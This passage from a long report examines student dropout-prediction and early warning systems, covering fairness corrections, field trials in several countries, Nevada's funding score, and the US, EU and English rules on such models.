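| GBCP | 5 | 8 |

A third of the successful students in this category got a false alarm, compared with 3.4% of successful women and 6.9% of successful men. No correction was a clear improvement. GetFair and the reject option each removed one of the six false alarms but missed three more students, even though the reject option treated this category as the deprived group. MBS removed all six but missed nine more students.

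This category has so few students that one person changes the false alarm rate by 5.6 points. The 95% interval for the uncorrected rate is wide, from about 12% to 57%, but still above the rates for men and women. A method fitted separately to each group has almost no data for this one. However, the model missed a smaller share of struggling students in this category than among women or men.

### How far the Ontario results apply elsewhere

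The replica may not make the same errors as the system the college bought. The researchers had no flag rates or scores from the real system for comparison. They expect the patterns to recur elsewhere, but not the exact numbers. All the records come from one college and predate the limit on student visas that Canada introduced in 2024, which may have changed who enrols there.

The researchers also had to simplify several methods. GetFair normally adjusts a whole model, but here it adjusted only a cut-off, and GBCP was designed for a different purpose. The poor results are therefore stronger evidence against these adapted versions than against the original methods. The researchers left out a seventh method because it works only for two groups, and comparing domestic with international students would have taken months of computing. The data had no usable information on race, disability or family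 income. Each correction dealt with one characteristic at a time, so the study doesn't show how the corrections affected overlapping groups such as older international women.

The other studies in this section also tested corrections on past or simulated data. None of them shows whether a corrected model led to better help for any student.

### Following students on and off the list

A college can compare the lists of flagged students before and after a correction and count the students added or removed. It needs only the two lists and, for a test on past students, their outcomes, not access to the vendor's model. The figures below are rounded estimates from the published Ontario rates.

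| Correction | Taken off the list: completed | Taken off: did not complete | Put on the list: completed | Put on: did not complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cut-offs, residency | 430 | 510 | 360 | 280 |
| Reject option, residency | 30 | 50 | 610 | 450 |
| Bias mitigation, residency | 130 | 580 | 0 | 0 |
| MBS, gender | 1,450 | 3,400 | 0 | 0 |

By these counts, MBS missed about 2.3 more students for every false alarm it removed, so it would be worth using only if a false alarm did more than 2.3 times as much harm as a missed student. For bias mitigation, the ratio is about 4.5. Few people would accept either trade-off if a flag leads to an offer of tutoring. MBS nearly closed the gap in false alarms between men and women, but measuring that gap alone would not reveal the additional missed students.

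Tracking how students move in the risk ranking can also reveal changes that error rates miss. When Yu and colleagues added the four demographic inputs to their dropout model, the error rates barely changed, but the ranking did. Among the 6,939 online students in the test, those without high financial need moved up the risk list by about 105 places on average, and those with high need moved down by 60, although the high-need students dropped out more often. Yu and colleagues see this as slightly fairer, because the model stopped adding to the disadvantage of poorer students. But if the university called students from the top of the list, poorer students would have been a little less likely to get a call.

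A shift of 60 places among nearly 7,000 students matters mainly to those near the cut-off. A university can check which students lost a place, which students gained one, and what their records have in common. Advisers who know some of these students could judge whether the new list is better, which they can't do from a fairness score of 0.69. They could also count how many of the students taken off the list had left by the end of the year. The students added to the list are harder to judge, because some will have succeeded thanks to the help they got.

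## What happens to students after a prediction

To find out whether a flag helped students, researchers need to compare them with similar students who weren't flagged. Some have introduced early warning systems in randomly chosen schools. Others have compared students whose scores fell just above or just below the cut-off for a flag.

### Trials in schools

*Getting students on track for graduation* (Faria, Sorensen and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial in 73 high schools in three Midwestern states. In the 2014–15 school year, 37 randomly chosen schools started using an early warning system and the other 36 carried on as before. The table shows the results for 37,671 students in their first or second year.

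| After one year | With the system | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Missed at least 10% of teaching time | 10% | 14% |
| Failed at least one course | 21% | 26% |
| Grade average of 2.0 or lower | 17% | 19% |
| Suspended at least once | 9% | 9% |
| Too few credits to graduate on time | 14% | 14% |

Only the differences in absence and course failure are statistically significant. In their summary of the trial, Perdomo and colleagues mention the fall in absence but not the fall in course failure, which makes the system look less useful than it was.

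It isn't clear what produced these gains. According to REL Midwest's *Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System*, a summary of the trial, only two schools ran the full programme at a moderate or high level, and eight dropped it during the year. Schools with the system were more likely than the others to have a team responsible for at-risk students, but they did not review their data more often or offer more kinds of help. Having a team may have been enough to make staff follow up absences.

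*An Efficacy Study of a Ninth-Grade Early Warning Indicator Intervention* (Mac Iver, Stein and colleagues, 2019) tested a more expensive approach in 41 high schools in one southern state. Twenty of the schools each got a half-time coach, who looked for ninth-graders with poor attendance, bad behaviour or failed courses and led a team that tried to help them. The Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, puts the cost at about $44,000 per school a year.

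The coaches had no significant effect on the two main outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance, the attendance rate and the share of course credits earned. After adjusting for differences between students and schools, the odds of chronic absence, a secondary outcome, were about a fifth lower in schools with a coach. But *Overview and Evaluation of an Early Warning Indicator and Intervention System* (Davis and Mac Iver, 2022) reports unadjusted rates of 16.5% with a coach and 16.6% without, so this result depends heavily on the adjustment.

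Davis and Mac Iver point out that the schools without a coach could also see the state's early warning data. The trial therefore compared flags plus a coach with flags alone, so it can't show what the flags achieved.

Neither trial followed students to graduation. The best evidence on how early warning systems affect graduation comes from Wisconsin, where Perdomo and colleagues compared students whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off for a red label. These students' scores differ by as little as a fraction of a point, so they are practically alike except that some get a red label and others a yellow one. If red labels lead to useful help, the graduation rate should jump at the cut-off.

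This comparison covers 1,888 students within one point of the cut-off, in districts that looked at the scores at least once a year. A red label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% interval −2 to 11.6). A yellow label instead of a green one raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.1). Both intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no benefit as well as a large one.

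In Wisconsin, 11% of a year group of about 65,000 get a red label. If the 4.8-point gain held for all of them, the state would have roughly 340 more graduates a year, and its graduation rate would rise by half a point. But the comparison covers only students near the cut-off, and those with the lowest scores may need much more help than a counsellor can give.

Flagging students can help them only as much as the support that follows. In *Unpacking Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in a Large-Scale Dropout-Prevention Experiment*, Dee, Gibbs and colleagues (2026) tested a well-established support programme with 2,528 students in two disadvantaged urban districts. Its effect on graduation varied between the sites and was small and not statistically significant, so even a perfect model that sent students to this programme would have achieved little more.

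### What a list added in Guatemala

In Guatemala, about a third of pupils leave school between sixth and seventh grade. *Scalable Early Warning Systems for School Dropout Prevention* (Haimovich, Vazquez and Adelman, 2021) tested a programme there in about 4,000 primary schools. One group of schools got a half-day training and a manual on keeping pupils in school. A second group also got a list of the sixth-graders whom a model rated most likely to leave, and a third got the training, the list and reminders. The remaining schools got none of these.

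The programme cut dropout by an average of 1.3 percentage points and cost under $3 per pupil. The reduction was between 1.1 and 1.5 points in all three groups, so adding the list made no detectable difference to the overall reduction.

The list seemed to change who benefited. In schools with training alone, dropout fell by 3.2 points among boys and not at all among girls. In schools with a list, it fell by about 1.1 to 1.3 points for both. Before the programme, principals had marked boys as at risk 1.5 times as often as girls, although boys were 13% less likely to drop out. The list probably corrected this mistake and moved some help from boys to girls, but this explanation is only suggestive because the separate estimates for boys and girls in schools with lists are not statistically significant.

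Evaluations should also compare a model with what staff would do without it. In Guatemala, teachers and principals reported fewer than 5% of the pupils who went on to leave. They may have recognised more of these pupils than they reported, because each report created extra paperwork.

### Attendance flags in Florida

Yusuf Canbolat, an analyst in the Pasco County school district near Tampa, used the same cut-off method as the Wisconsin researchers. The district's system counts absences rather than using a trained model, and marks a student "at risk" after seven missed days and "off track" after 18.

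The "at risk" mark had no effect on attendance. The "off track" mark reduced chronic absence among better-off students but had no significant effect on poorer ones. Two accounts agree on who benefited but differ on the size of the reduction. CEEP's *Early Warning for Whom?* (2024), a policy brief, puts it at 1.3 percentage points, or 22%, while Harvard CEPR's *Do Early Warning Systems Work?* reports a fall from 5.9% to 4.0%, about a third.

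Poorer students miss school for reasons a call from a teacher can't fix. Canbolat told Education Week (2024) that these students are more likely to have jobs, look after siblings, or lack stable housing and transport. The system also flagged more students than staff could help. In the two years he studied, 28% of students were "at risk" and 16% were "off track". According to KQED, schools focused on the most severe cases.

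A count of absences identifies poor and rich students with 18 missed days equally reliably, but the help that followed worked for only one of these groups. Equal error rates would not have solved this problem.

### Trials in colleges

TASO, a British centre that studies what works in higher education, commissioned trials at Nottingham Trent University and Sheffield Hallam University. All the at-risk students in the trials got an email about available support, and a randomly chosen group also got a phone call from an adviser. The call made no measurable difference to students' engagement at either university. The Nottingham Trent analysis included over 2,100 students, according to Wonkhe, so a large effect would probably have shown up. Because every student got the email, the trials didn't test whether contacting flagged students is better than not contacting them.

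A trial at Curtin University in Australia included flagged students who got no extra contact but could still use the university's ordinary services. Among the students who were contacted, first-year students at medium risk got digital messages, and those at high risk got messages and phone calls, according to ACSES, the Australian Centre for Student Equity and Success. Higher Education Whisperer (2025), a university teacher's blog, reports that the students who got this help were more likely to withdraw early from a course but no more likely to pass it.

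An early withdrawal benefits the student by keeping a fail off their record, but it would not count as a success in a study that measures only pass rates.

Ho (2026) describes another Australian trial, in which 901 of 1,800 second- and third-year commerce students counted as academically at risk. With half of the students flagged, advisers would still have to decide whom to call first.

The most favourable college result comes from a study without random assignment. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025) found that 1,859 university students who got support after a prediction failed fewer courses than matched students who did not. Matching can only account for differences that appear in the records, so if the students who accepted help were also more determined to pass, some of the gain would have happened anyway.

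### Sending help to schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin could target help just as well without scoring individual students. They trained one model on all the data and another on only school and district data, such as school size, average test scores and local income. They compared the 11% of students whom each model rated least likely to graduate.

| Students rated in the bottom 11% | All data | School and district data only |
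|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Male | nearly 63% | 52.5% |
| Average attendance | 88% | 91% |
| Test scores, in standard deviations below the mean | about 1.1 | about 0.7 |

Whether a more accurate list leads to more graduates depends on how help affects students. If help adds 5 percentage points to the chance of graduating for anyone whose chance is below 95%, students with an average chance of 61% gain as much as students with an average chance of 68%, and the more accurate list has no advantage. With 7,150 students on each list, helping either group would lead to about 360 extra graduates.

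The assumption may be wrong, and help might instead prevent a fixed share of dropouts, say one in eight. Without help, about 2,790 students on the individual list and 2,290 on the school list would not graduate. Helping the students on the individual list would then produce about 350 extra graduates a year, compared with about 290 for the school list. Wisconsin would have to decide whether the 60 additional graduates justified collecting and scoring every student's records.

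The evidence on this point is mixed. In Guatemala the programme helped pupils at the highest risk most and those at very low risk hardly at all, which favours the individual list. In Pasco County the flags helped only better-off students. Perdomo and colleagues suggest students on the school list may respond better to help because they are closer to graduating.

Their case also depends on how segregated Wisconsin is. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for 10% of students who leave without a diploma. In these five schools, over two-thirds of students are Black or Hispanic and more than 90% qualify for free or reduced-price lunches. If every school had the same mix of students, school data would not help identify students at risk. Perdomo and colleagues think their conclusion might hold in Minnesota or Illinois, but warn against applying it to places with a very different social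 geography, such as New York City.

Help for whole schools can include smaller classes and better buildings, which no one can give to a single student, and it doesn't label anybody. Its main drawback is that it can miss struggling students in successful districts. About 10% of the students in the test were not on the school list even though the individual model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues expect counsellors in these schools to have more time for such students, but didn't measure this.

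There is some evidence from Nevada that help for whole schools can work. *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025) found that extra support for the state's lowest-rated schools generally improved maths and English results, particularly in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. The gains were somewhat smaller for pupils the state counts as at risk than for others in the same schools, so targeting a school doesn't guarantee that the pupils who most need help benefit most.

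### What a wrong label does

Wisconsin sent its labels to schools rather than to students. Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, two Black students at a high school near Milwaukee, first heard of the system from a reporter. In their account for The Markup, Townsend says such labels make people feel "less than", and Newton says "high risk" does nothing to motivate students to graduate. Neither describes a teacher or counsellor acting on a label, so their account is evidence of how they felt about the system once they knew of it, but not of whether it changed how they were treated.

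Townsend also describes the kind of harm a false alarm could do. After Townsend had a year of uneven grades, her counsellor would not recommend her for Advanced Placement courses. Newton and her parents encouraged her to apply anyway, and she now takes two and enjoys them. The counsellor based this on her past courses, but a red label could discourage a student in the same way, and not every student has a friend who would encourage them to apply anyway.

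The Markup's investigation concluded only that the scores may be making educators see students of colour more negatively. Older experiments show how this could happen. For *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers at an elementary school that a test had identified pupils who were about to make rapid progress. They had actually picked these pupils at random. By the end of the year, the chosen pupils had gained more on an IQ test than their classmates, mainly in the first two grades. Stephen Raudenbush's 1984 review of 18 such experiments found that the effect was larger when teachers had known the pupils for two weeks or less.

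Wisconsin's counsellors usually haven't met the ninth-graders they sort by label, so the labels could have a strong influence. But the experiments gave teachers good news that was false, while a red label is bad news from a model with some accuracy, so the experiments' results may not apply to red labels. There is little evidence on how teachers react to real risk scores.

The comparison at Wisconsin's cut-off is an indirect test of whether false alarms harm students, because most students near the cut-off graduate, so most red labels there are false alarms. If the label did more harm than the help did good, students just inside the red zone would graduate less often than those just outside it. They are estimated to graduate more often, and the 95% interval excludes an average drop of more than about 2 percentage points. Perdomo and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they looked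 only at non-white students.

This is reassuring about graduation but not about much else, since a student whose counsellor steers her away from advanced maths can still graduate on time. The comparison also can't separate the benefits of tutoring from the harm of the label, so one could be partly offsetting the other.

### Money that follows a score in Nevada

Nevada uses a score to distribute funding for at-risk pupils. State law defines them as the fifth of pupils who most need extra help to graduate, according to the Nevada Department of Education's *The Use of GRAD Score to Identify At-Risk Weighted Funding*. The state used to count every pupil who qualified for free or reduced-price lunches. Since 2023–24 it has used the GRAD score, which the software company Infinite Campus calculates from about 70 pieces of information on attendance, grades, behaviour, home and economic stability.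 Scores run from 50 to 150, and The Nevada Independent's *Nevada's new education funding formula 'a huge stride' but funding needs persist* gives the cut-off as 72.

The figures below come from the Nevada Department of Education, except the last column, which is the money divided by the number of pupils.

| School year | Measure | Pupils who brought funding | Money | Per pupil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
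| 2022–23 | Lunch eligibility | 271,618 | $66.9 million | $246 |
| 2023–24 | GRAD score | 63,049 | $197.8 million | $3,138 |
| 2024–25 | GRAD score | 60,727 | $200.1 million | $3,294 |

The number of pupils fell by more than three-quarters while the money tripled. The score flagged 97,395 pupils in 2023–24, but schools received no at-risk money for about a third of them because they already received a higher amount for those pupils as English learners or special education students.

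After the change, a school that failed to get a pupil counted lost about $3,300, up from $246. Not every district gained from the larger budget. Elko County's funding fell from $1.6 million under the old rule to less than $1.2 million in the first year of the new one. Washoe County, which includes Reno, went from $4.3 million to $15.4 million and then down to $10.4 million.

In an evaluation for the state, Tanner and colleagues found that the score flagged 46% of Black pupils, 23% of Hispanic pupils, 9% of white pupils and 4% of Asian pupils. The score doesn't use race, so the differences come from the other data it uses. The evaluation did not compare scores with who later graduated, so we can't tell from it whether the score makes more mistakes for one group than another. Tanner and colleagues call the score better targeted than older measures, but they assume that it predicts graduation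 accurately.

Pupils' test results suggest how many struggling pupils the score leaves out. In English, 60% of at-risk pupils and 26% of the others scored at the lowest level. If a fifth of the tested pupils were at risk, about 33 of every 100 scored at the lowest level, and about 21 of those, nearly two-thirds, were not flagged as at risk. The share is almost the same in maths. Not all of these unflagged pupils are errors, since some will graduate and some bring their school funding as English learners. But a teacher who saw their results would probably say they need help.

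The at-risk flag also often changes from one year to the next. Of the pupils whose scores qualified them for at-risk funding in 2022, 47% no longer qualified a year later. Some had moved away or graduated, but 27% of the original group no longer qualified because their scores had risen. A small school can lose all its at-risk funding this way. The charter school Amplus Academy had 39 funded pupils in 2023–24 and none the year after, so its at-risk funding fell from $122,385 to zero.

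A rising score may mean that the extra help worked. Educate Nevada Now, an advocacy group, complains that pupils lose their eligibility just as they begin to succeed. This is another self-negating prediction, but here the school loses money for making it wrong. The state also defines at-risk pupils as the lowest-scoring fifth, so it would flag the same number whether everybody's chances of graduating improved or got worse.

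Schools can't easily check the scores because Infinite Campus doesn't disclose how much each factor counts. Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm* reported criticism of this in the legislature in January 2025. Some principals told researchers they didn't know what the factors were, so they may leave out information that would have lowered a pupil's score. Such a gap in the records can cost the school the same $3,300 as an error in the model.

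The State Board of Education asked for the evaluation in December 2024, after schools had complained about lost funding. Tanner and colleagues published it in October 2025 and wrote that the state could flag more pupils, which would make each school's funding steadier but, with the same budget, leave less money for each flagged pupil.

### The sheriff's list in Pasco County

In Pasco County, Florida, where 18 absences led to a call home, the sheriff's office used school records to list pupils who might become criminals. The *Tampa Bay Times* reported in November 2020 that the office had combined grades, attendance and discipline records with child-welfare histories. The list had 420 pupils on it, and neither they nor their parents were told. The office said its deputies in schools used the list to offer mentoring and support.

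Early warning systems commonly use low grades and absences, which are much weaker evidence of future crime than of future course failure. A pupil wrongly listed by the sheriff became a potential suspect and couldn't object, because the list was secret. No one knows how many of the 420 would ever have broken the law.

By the rule from the first section, a school should act when the risk exceeds *f* / (*f* + *m*). If only the pupils' interests count, the harm of a miss, *m*, is 0 for a police list, so the cut-off is 1 and the school should not pass on any names. The police would answer that *m* should include the victims of crimes they could have prevented, but they would need evidence that listing pupils prevents crimes and a model that can identify future offenders.

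### Classes built from predicted friendships

Schools can also use predicted friendships to assign pupils to classes. Wang, Bedant and colleagues (2024), in *From Friendship Networks to Classroom Dynamics*, used survey data from Chinese middle schools to predict which pupils would become friends if placed in the same class. They then searched for the class assignments that would raise test scores most.

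The method assumes that friends influence pupils more than other classmates do. If every classmate had the same influence, dividing pupils differently would not raise average learning, because moving a strong pupil from one class to another would help the second class as much as it hurt the first. If pupils learn mainly from friends, the effect of moving a strong pupil depends on whether that pupil is popular and with whom.

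The friendship model uses only what a principal knows when pupils arrive, such as gender, interests and rank in primary school. It gives each pair a number *u* for how attractive pupil *j* is to pupil *i* as a friend, and converts it into a probability:

P(*i* chooses *j*) = e^(*u* for *j*) / sum of e^(*u*) over all of *i*'s classmates.

Suppose a pupil has three classmates whose attractions are 2, 1 and 0, which gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% of being the pupil's friend. If they ranked at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 in primary school, where 1 is the top of the class, the friend's expected rank is 0.74. If the principal then moves the first classmate to the other class, the probabilities for the other two rise to 73% and 27%, and the expected rank falls to 0.42.

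Wang and colleagues estimate that raising friends' average rank by 0.1 raises a pupil's score on a later test of cognitive ability by 0.108 points, or 13% of a standard deviation. The pupil in the example would therefore lose about 0.35 points. To separate the influence of friends from the choice of friends, they relied on the random assignment of 5,860 of the pupils to classes. The estimate is still very uncertain, with a 95% interval that runs from almost zero to nearly twice the published value.

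A computer divided the pupils of two classes at random, swapped pairs of pupils, kept the swaps that raised the average predicted benefit from friends, and repeated this many times. Each class had to keep a balanced number of boys and girls. The best division raised the average by 1.9% compared with the existing random one, partly by leaving a few disruptive pupils to make friends almost only with each other. The model predicted severe harm for them. Adding a penalty for unequal benefits reduced the gain to 1.2% but left nobody in that position.

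These gains are small, and they exist only in a simulation. The survey data did not include the names of pupils' friends, only whether none, one or two, or most of a pupil's best friends had certain traits, such as being a girl or coming from the area. For nine of ten traits, the model predicted these answers better than a simple rule that treats all classmates alike. Wang and colleagues also note that the model predicts strong separation between boys and girls, as in real classes, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they trained it with a penalty for friendships between dissimilar pupils.

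### The Air Force Academy experiment

An experiment at the US Air Force Academy, published in 2013 by the economists Scott Carrell, Bruce Sacerdote and James West, shows what can happen when a school acts on such predictions. The Academy divides each entering class into squadrons of about thirty first-year students, who live and study together. In earlier years it had assigned students at random, and the weakest students got better grades in squadrons with more students who had high verbal test scores.

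The researchers used this pattern to design squadrons that should help the weakest third of students. They grouped these students with many strong ones and put most of the middle students in squadrons of their own. They placed half of the new students in the designed squadrons and the other half in randomly formed ones for comparison.

The weakest students in the designed squadrons got lower grades than similar students in the random ones. Wang and colleagues describe this as a failure to improve, but the original study found a statistically significant loss. The middle students, whom the design was not meant to help, did better. Inside the mixed squadrons, weak and strong students had mostly chosen friends and study partners from their own group.

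In link prediction terms, the design relied on false links. The earlier records correctly showed that weak students did better in squadrons with strong students, but those squadrons also had middle students, who may have connected the weak and strong ones. Removing the middle students changed who became friends with whom, which records from the random squadrons could not have shown.

Wang and colleagues present their friendship model as an answer to this problem, since it predicts new friendships for every possible class. But it assumes that how appealing one pupil finds another as a friend does not depend on who else is in the class. If weak students avoid strong ones more when a class is split into two extremes, the model will make the same kind of mistake as the Academy's design. Carrell and his colleagues discovered that mistake because they had kept half of the students in randomly assigned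 squadrons. A principal who reassigned a whole year group according to a model would have no such comparison group.

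## Rules, purchasing and consent

The pupils on the Pasco County sheriff's list had no way to find out they were on it. Where students live determines whether they can see a prediction about themselves, correct it or file a complaint about it. The rules changed in both the United States and the European Union in 2026.

### Student records in the United States

The main federal law on student records, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), applies to schools and colleges that receive money from the US Department of Education. They need written consent before they disclose identifiable information from a student's records, unless an exception applies. Parents give this consent until the student turns 18 or enters college.

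Hridi and colleagues write that FERPA prohibits transferring student data across networks, and give this as a reason for using federated learning. The regulations are looser than that, and three of the exceptions matter for prediction:

- A school may give records to a vendor that does work its own staff would otherwise do, if the school keeps direct control over how the vendor uses them. EdLaw's *Disclosure conditions, the school-official exception, and redisclosure* reproduces the current text.
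- Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), organisations that carry out studies for schools may receive records without consent to develop or validate "predictive tests" or to improve instruction. They need a written agreement and must destroy the data afterwards.
- Authorised representatives of education authorities may see records to audit or evaluate publicly supported programmes, according to eCFR's *What conditions apply to disclosure of information*.

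Two districts that want to train a dropout model together can therefore probably do so under a study agreement, but they can't just email each other named records. They could also share data with everything that identifies a student removed, since FERPA doesn't cover it. This is difficult for a network showing which classmates talk to each other. A student who remembers how many classmates she and her two best friends talked to may be able to find all three of them in the network, even without names.

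FERPA doesn't require predictions to be accurate. The U.S. Department of Education's regulations let parents and adult students ask a school to amend a record, and provide for a hearing. This helps a student whose record shows absences that never happened. It probably doesn't help a student who thinks his 70% risk score is too high, because 30 of every 100 students with that score are expected to succeed, and the score could be correct even if he is one of them. The Supreme Court decided in 2002 that students can't sue under FERPA, so their only federal remedy is a complaint to the department.

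### Unequal effects without intent

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. For decades the Education Department's regulations also covered disparate impact, where a neutral policy harms one group more than others without good reason. The Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that individuals could not sue over disparate impact, so only federal agencies could enforce that part of the regulations.

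The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in December 2025. The Education Department did the same in *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (2026), which took effect on 24 July 2026. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the department skipped the usual public comment and that 60 civil rights and education groups condemned the change.

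Under the old rules, a school could defend a policy with unequal effects by showing that it served an educational need, and it lost only if a less harmful alternative would have worked about as well. The U.S. Department of Education overstates that test when it argues that the rules let demographic data alone prove a violation and pushed schools into "racial balancing". Officials could once have asked Wisconsin why its system wrongly flagged so many more Black students than white ones, and whether a model using only school and district data would have worked about as well. Now the department investigates only intentional discrimination.

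Mitropoulos and Hildonen (2026) point out in *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI* that state civil rights laws still apply. In Illinois, for example, individuals can sue a public body over unequal racial effects. Mitropoulos and Hildonen also expected a court challenge to the new rule. The rule covers only Title VI, so it doesn't change the law on sex or disability, although the executive order behind it aims to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts". Courts can also infer intent from circumstantial evidence, including unequal results. But a school doesn't discriminate on purpose just by keeping a model that it knows produces a gap.

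García Mathewson reported in 2023 that a government body that treats people differently by race must have a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored method. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told her that a stigmatising label with no proven benefit might violate civil rights law. This part of the law still stands. An American school now takes a greater legal risk by using race as an input, or setting separate cut-offs by race to even out the errors, than by using a race-blind model that wrongly flags Black students far more often.

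### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places strict duties on "high-risk" systems. Four uses in education are on its list:

- deciding who is admitted to a school or college, or assigning people to one
- evaluating learning outcomes, including to steer a student's learning
- assessing what level of education a person will receive or be able to access
- detecting cheating in tests

The list doesn't mention dropout prediction. A score that puts pupils into a slower maths class would fall under the third use. A score used to decide which students a tutor calls is harder to classify, particularly if the model uses only records from before enrolment, which don't show what a student has learned on the course. Predicting links to form project groups doesn't fit any of the four uses well.

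A provider, the company or body that develops the system, can claim an exemption for a listed system by arguing that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares a decision that a human makes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, confirms that the provider must still document its reasoning and register the system. The exemption isn't open to systems that profile people, meaning that they process personal data automatically to evaluate or predict characteristics such as performance or behaviour. Every model that scores individual students does this, so a student risk model on the list is always high-risk.

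Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data for bias, make human oversight possible and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. Where appropriate, the instructions must also state how well the system performs for specific groups. Providers of education systems check their own compliance, without an outside inspector.

Schools that use such a system must follow its instructions, appoint competent staff to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell students that it is used in decisions about them. Public schools must also assess its effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must cover which groups the system could harm and how people can complain. Students can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them.

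A school that buys a tutoring tool and then uses its scores to sort pupils into tracks may also take on the provider's duties, because that use makes the tool a high-risk system.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties for schools do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 (Mills 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The EU's main reason was that the technical standards were late. The amendment did not defer duties already in force, such as the bans on certain practices (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*). The Act's original text also gave systems already in use at public authorities until August 2030 to comply.

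### England

Many local councils in England use a "risk of NEET" indicator to find pupils who may end up not in education, employment or training. It typically gives pupils points for factors such as poor attendance, low attainment or a past exclusion. A points system that staff wrote by hand would probably fall outside the EU's definition of AI, as would Pasco County's count of absences. The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act, so general law applies there whether or not a tool counts as AI.

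The Equality Act 2010 still restricts policies that discriminate unintentionally, a protection that American regulators have dropped. Under the Act, a policy that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful, whatever the intention, unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Suppose a council offers careers advice to the pupils with the highest scores, and exclusions add many points to a score. Girls, whom schools exclude less often, might then miss out on advice they need, and the council would have to justify giving exclusions so many points.

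Public bodies must also consider how their policies affect equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had broken this duty by using facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to check for racial or sex bias. The court held that the manufacturer's refusal to reveal its training data, for commercial reasons, did not excuse the police. State schools and councils have the same duty, so a vendor's refusal to answer questions is a poor defence for them too.

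### What the rules leave open

European data protection law gives people extra rights over decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects, and British law has a similar rule. It is unclear whether either rule covers a list of students for extra support.

A list of students to call with an offer of tutoring also decides who doesn't get a call. If the college has 75 places and no other way in, leaving a student off the list is close to a refusal. The counterargument is that an offer of tutoring takes nothing away, and students who aren't on the list can still use the ordinary services. It seems better to judge the list by what happens to students than by what the school calls it. Racine's middle schools also meant to help pupils when they used dropout labels to send some of them to a separate classroom.

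A decision can count as automated even when a person is involved. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, if a counsellor works down a vendor's list without looking at anything else, the score practically determines the decision.

No rule in any of these places requires a school to publish figures on false alarms and missed students by school or classroom. The AI Act comes closest, but its accuracy figures come from the provider and describe the system as a whole. Wisconsin was not required to do its analysis by race, which stayed inside the department until a reporter published it.

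### Privacy against audit

Nobody can check whether a model's errors differ by race if the data do not record race, as with the forum logs that Hridi and colleagues used. A school that keeps demographic details can make this check, but it also holds sensitive data that it could leak or misuse.

European law treats race, health and religion as especially sensitive, but not sex or income, so schools can check errors by sex or income more easily. The European Union had previously allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use the sensitive categories to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment extends this to more organisations, including schools that use the systems, if it is strictly necessary. In the United States, schools already hold data on pupils' race for federal reporting, and Mitropoulos and Hildonen note that federal data retention requirements are still in force.

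One way round the conflict is to have a trusted third party do the check:

1. The school gives each student a random code.
2. The vendor sends the auditor the codes with the scores and flags.
3. The school sends the auditor the codes with each student's group and final outcome.
4. The auditor joins the two files, counts the errors, reports the totals and deletes the data.

This arrangement keeps students' race from the vendor and their names from the auditor. In the United States, FERPA's exceptions for studies and audits can cover it. It is harder in the EU, where one of the safeguards for sensitive data bars other parties from accessing the data, so the auditor might have to send a program to the school and receive only the totals.

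Even without names, results for small groups can identify students. If a report says that the model missed both of the Black boys who failed in one class, everybody in the class knows who they are. To protect students' privacy, auditors can add random noise to each count. With a common setting, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 students, which is 35 percentage points in a class with four failing students but 0.35 points in a district with 400 failing students. It therefore makes sense to publish district figures and show classroom figures only to staff who already know the students.

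Guessing students' groups from their names or addresses avoids collecting the data, but wrong guesses hide part of the difference in error rates between groups. Suppose the false alarm rate is 30% in one group and 10% in the other, and the guess is wrong for a fifth of the students in each guessed group. The measured rates are then 26% and 14%, so the gap appears to be 12 points instead of 20.

In federated learning for link prediction, each class could send counts of its missed links by gender or disability along with its parameters, so the researchers would never need the personal data.

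### Consent when the data describe ties

If a student refuses to let a risk model use her records, the model can leave her out. This works less well when the model uses network data, because her classmates' records describe her too. If a classmate replies to her post or names her as a friend, his records show the link.

A school could honor a student's refusal by deleting all her links, but that also removes data about her classmates. In a class of 30 where six students refuse, 276 of the 435 possible pairs remain, or 63%. Features that count shared contacts depend on groups of three students, and only about half of the possible trios remain. A remaining student with ten contacts loses about two of them from the data on average, so she looks less connected than she is. If shy students refuse more often, the data will be least accurate for the students a teacher most wants to find.

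The school could instead keep her links to other students but make no predictions about her. Predictions about her classmates then stay accurate, but the school is still using data about her and should tell her this before she decides. Leaving details blank doesn't fully protect her either, because if friends tend to be alike, a model can often guess a missing trait from a student's contacts.

A prediction that two students would work well together concerns both of them, and one may like the idea while the other wants to be left alone. FERPA lets parents see only the part of a record about their own child, so if one student's parents asked about the prediction, the school would have to leave out the other student's name, without which the prediction means little. Schools could reasonably ask each student privately and tell them about the match only if both agree.

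Consent is also weak in schools because students can't easily say no to a teacher who marks their work. For this reason, European law discourages public bodies from relying on consent. Refusing is easier when the teacher uses a predictive model for an ungraded purpose and doesn't find out who refused.

### The obligation to act

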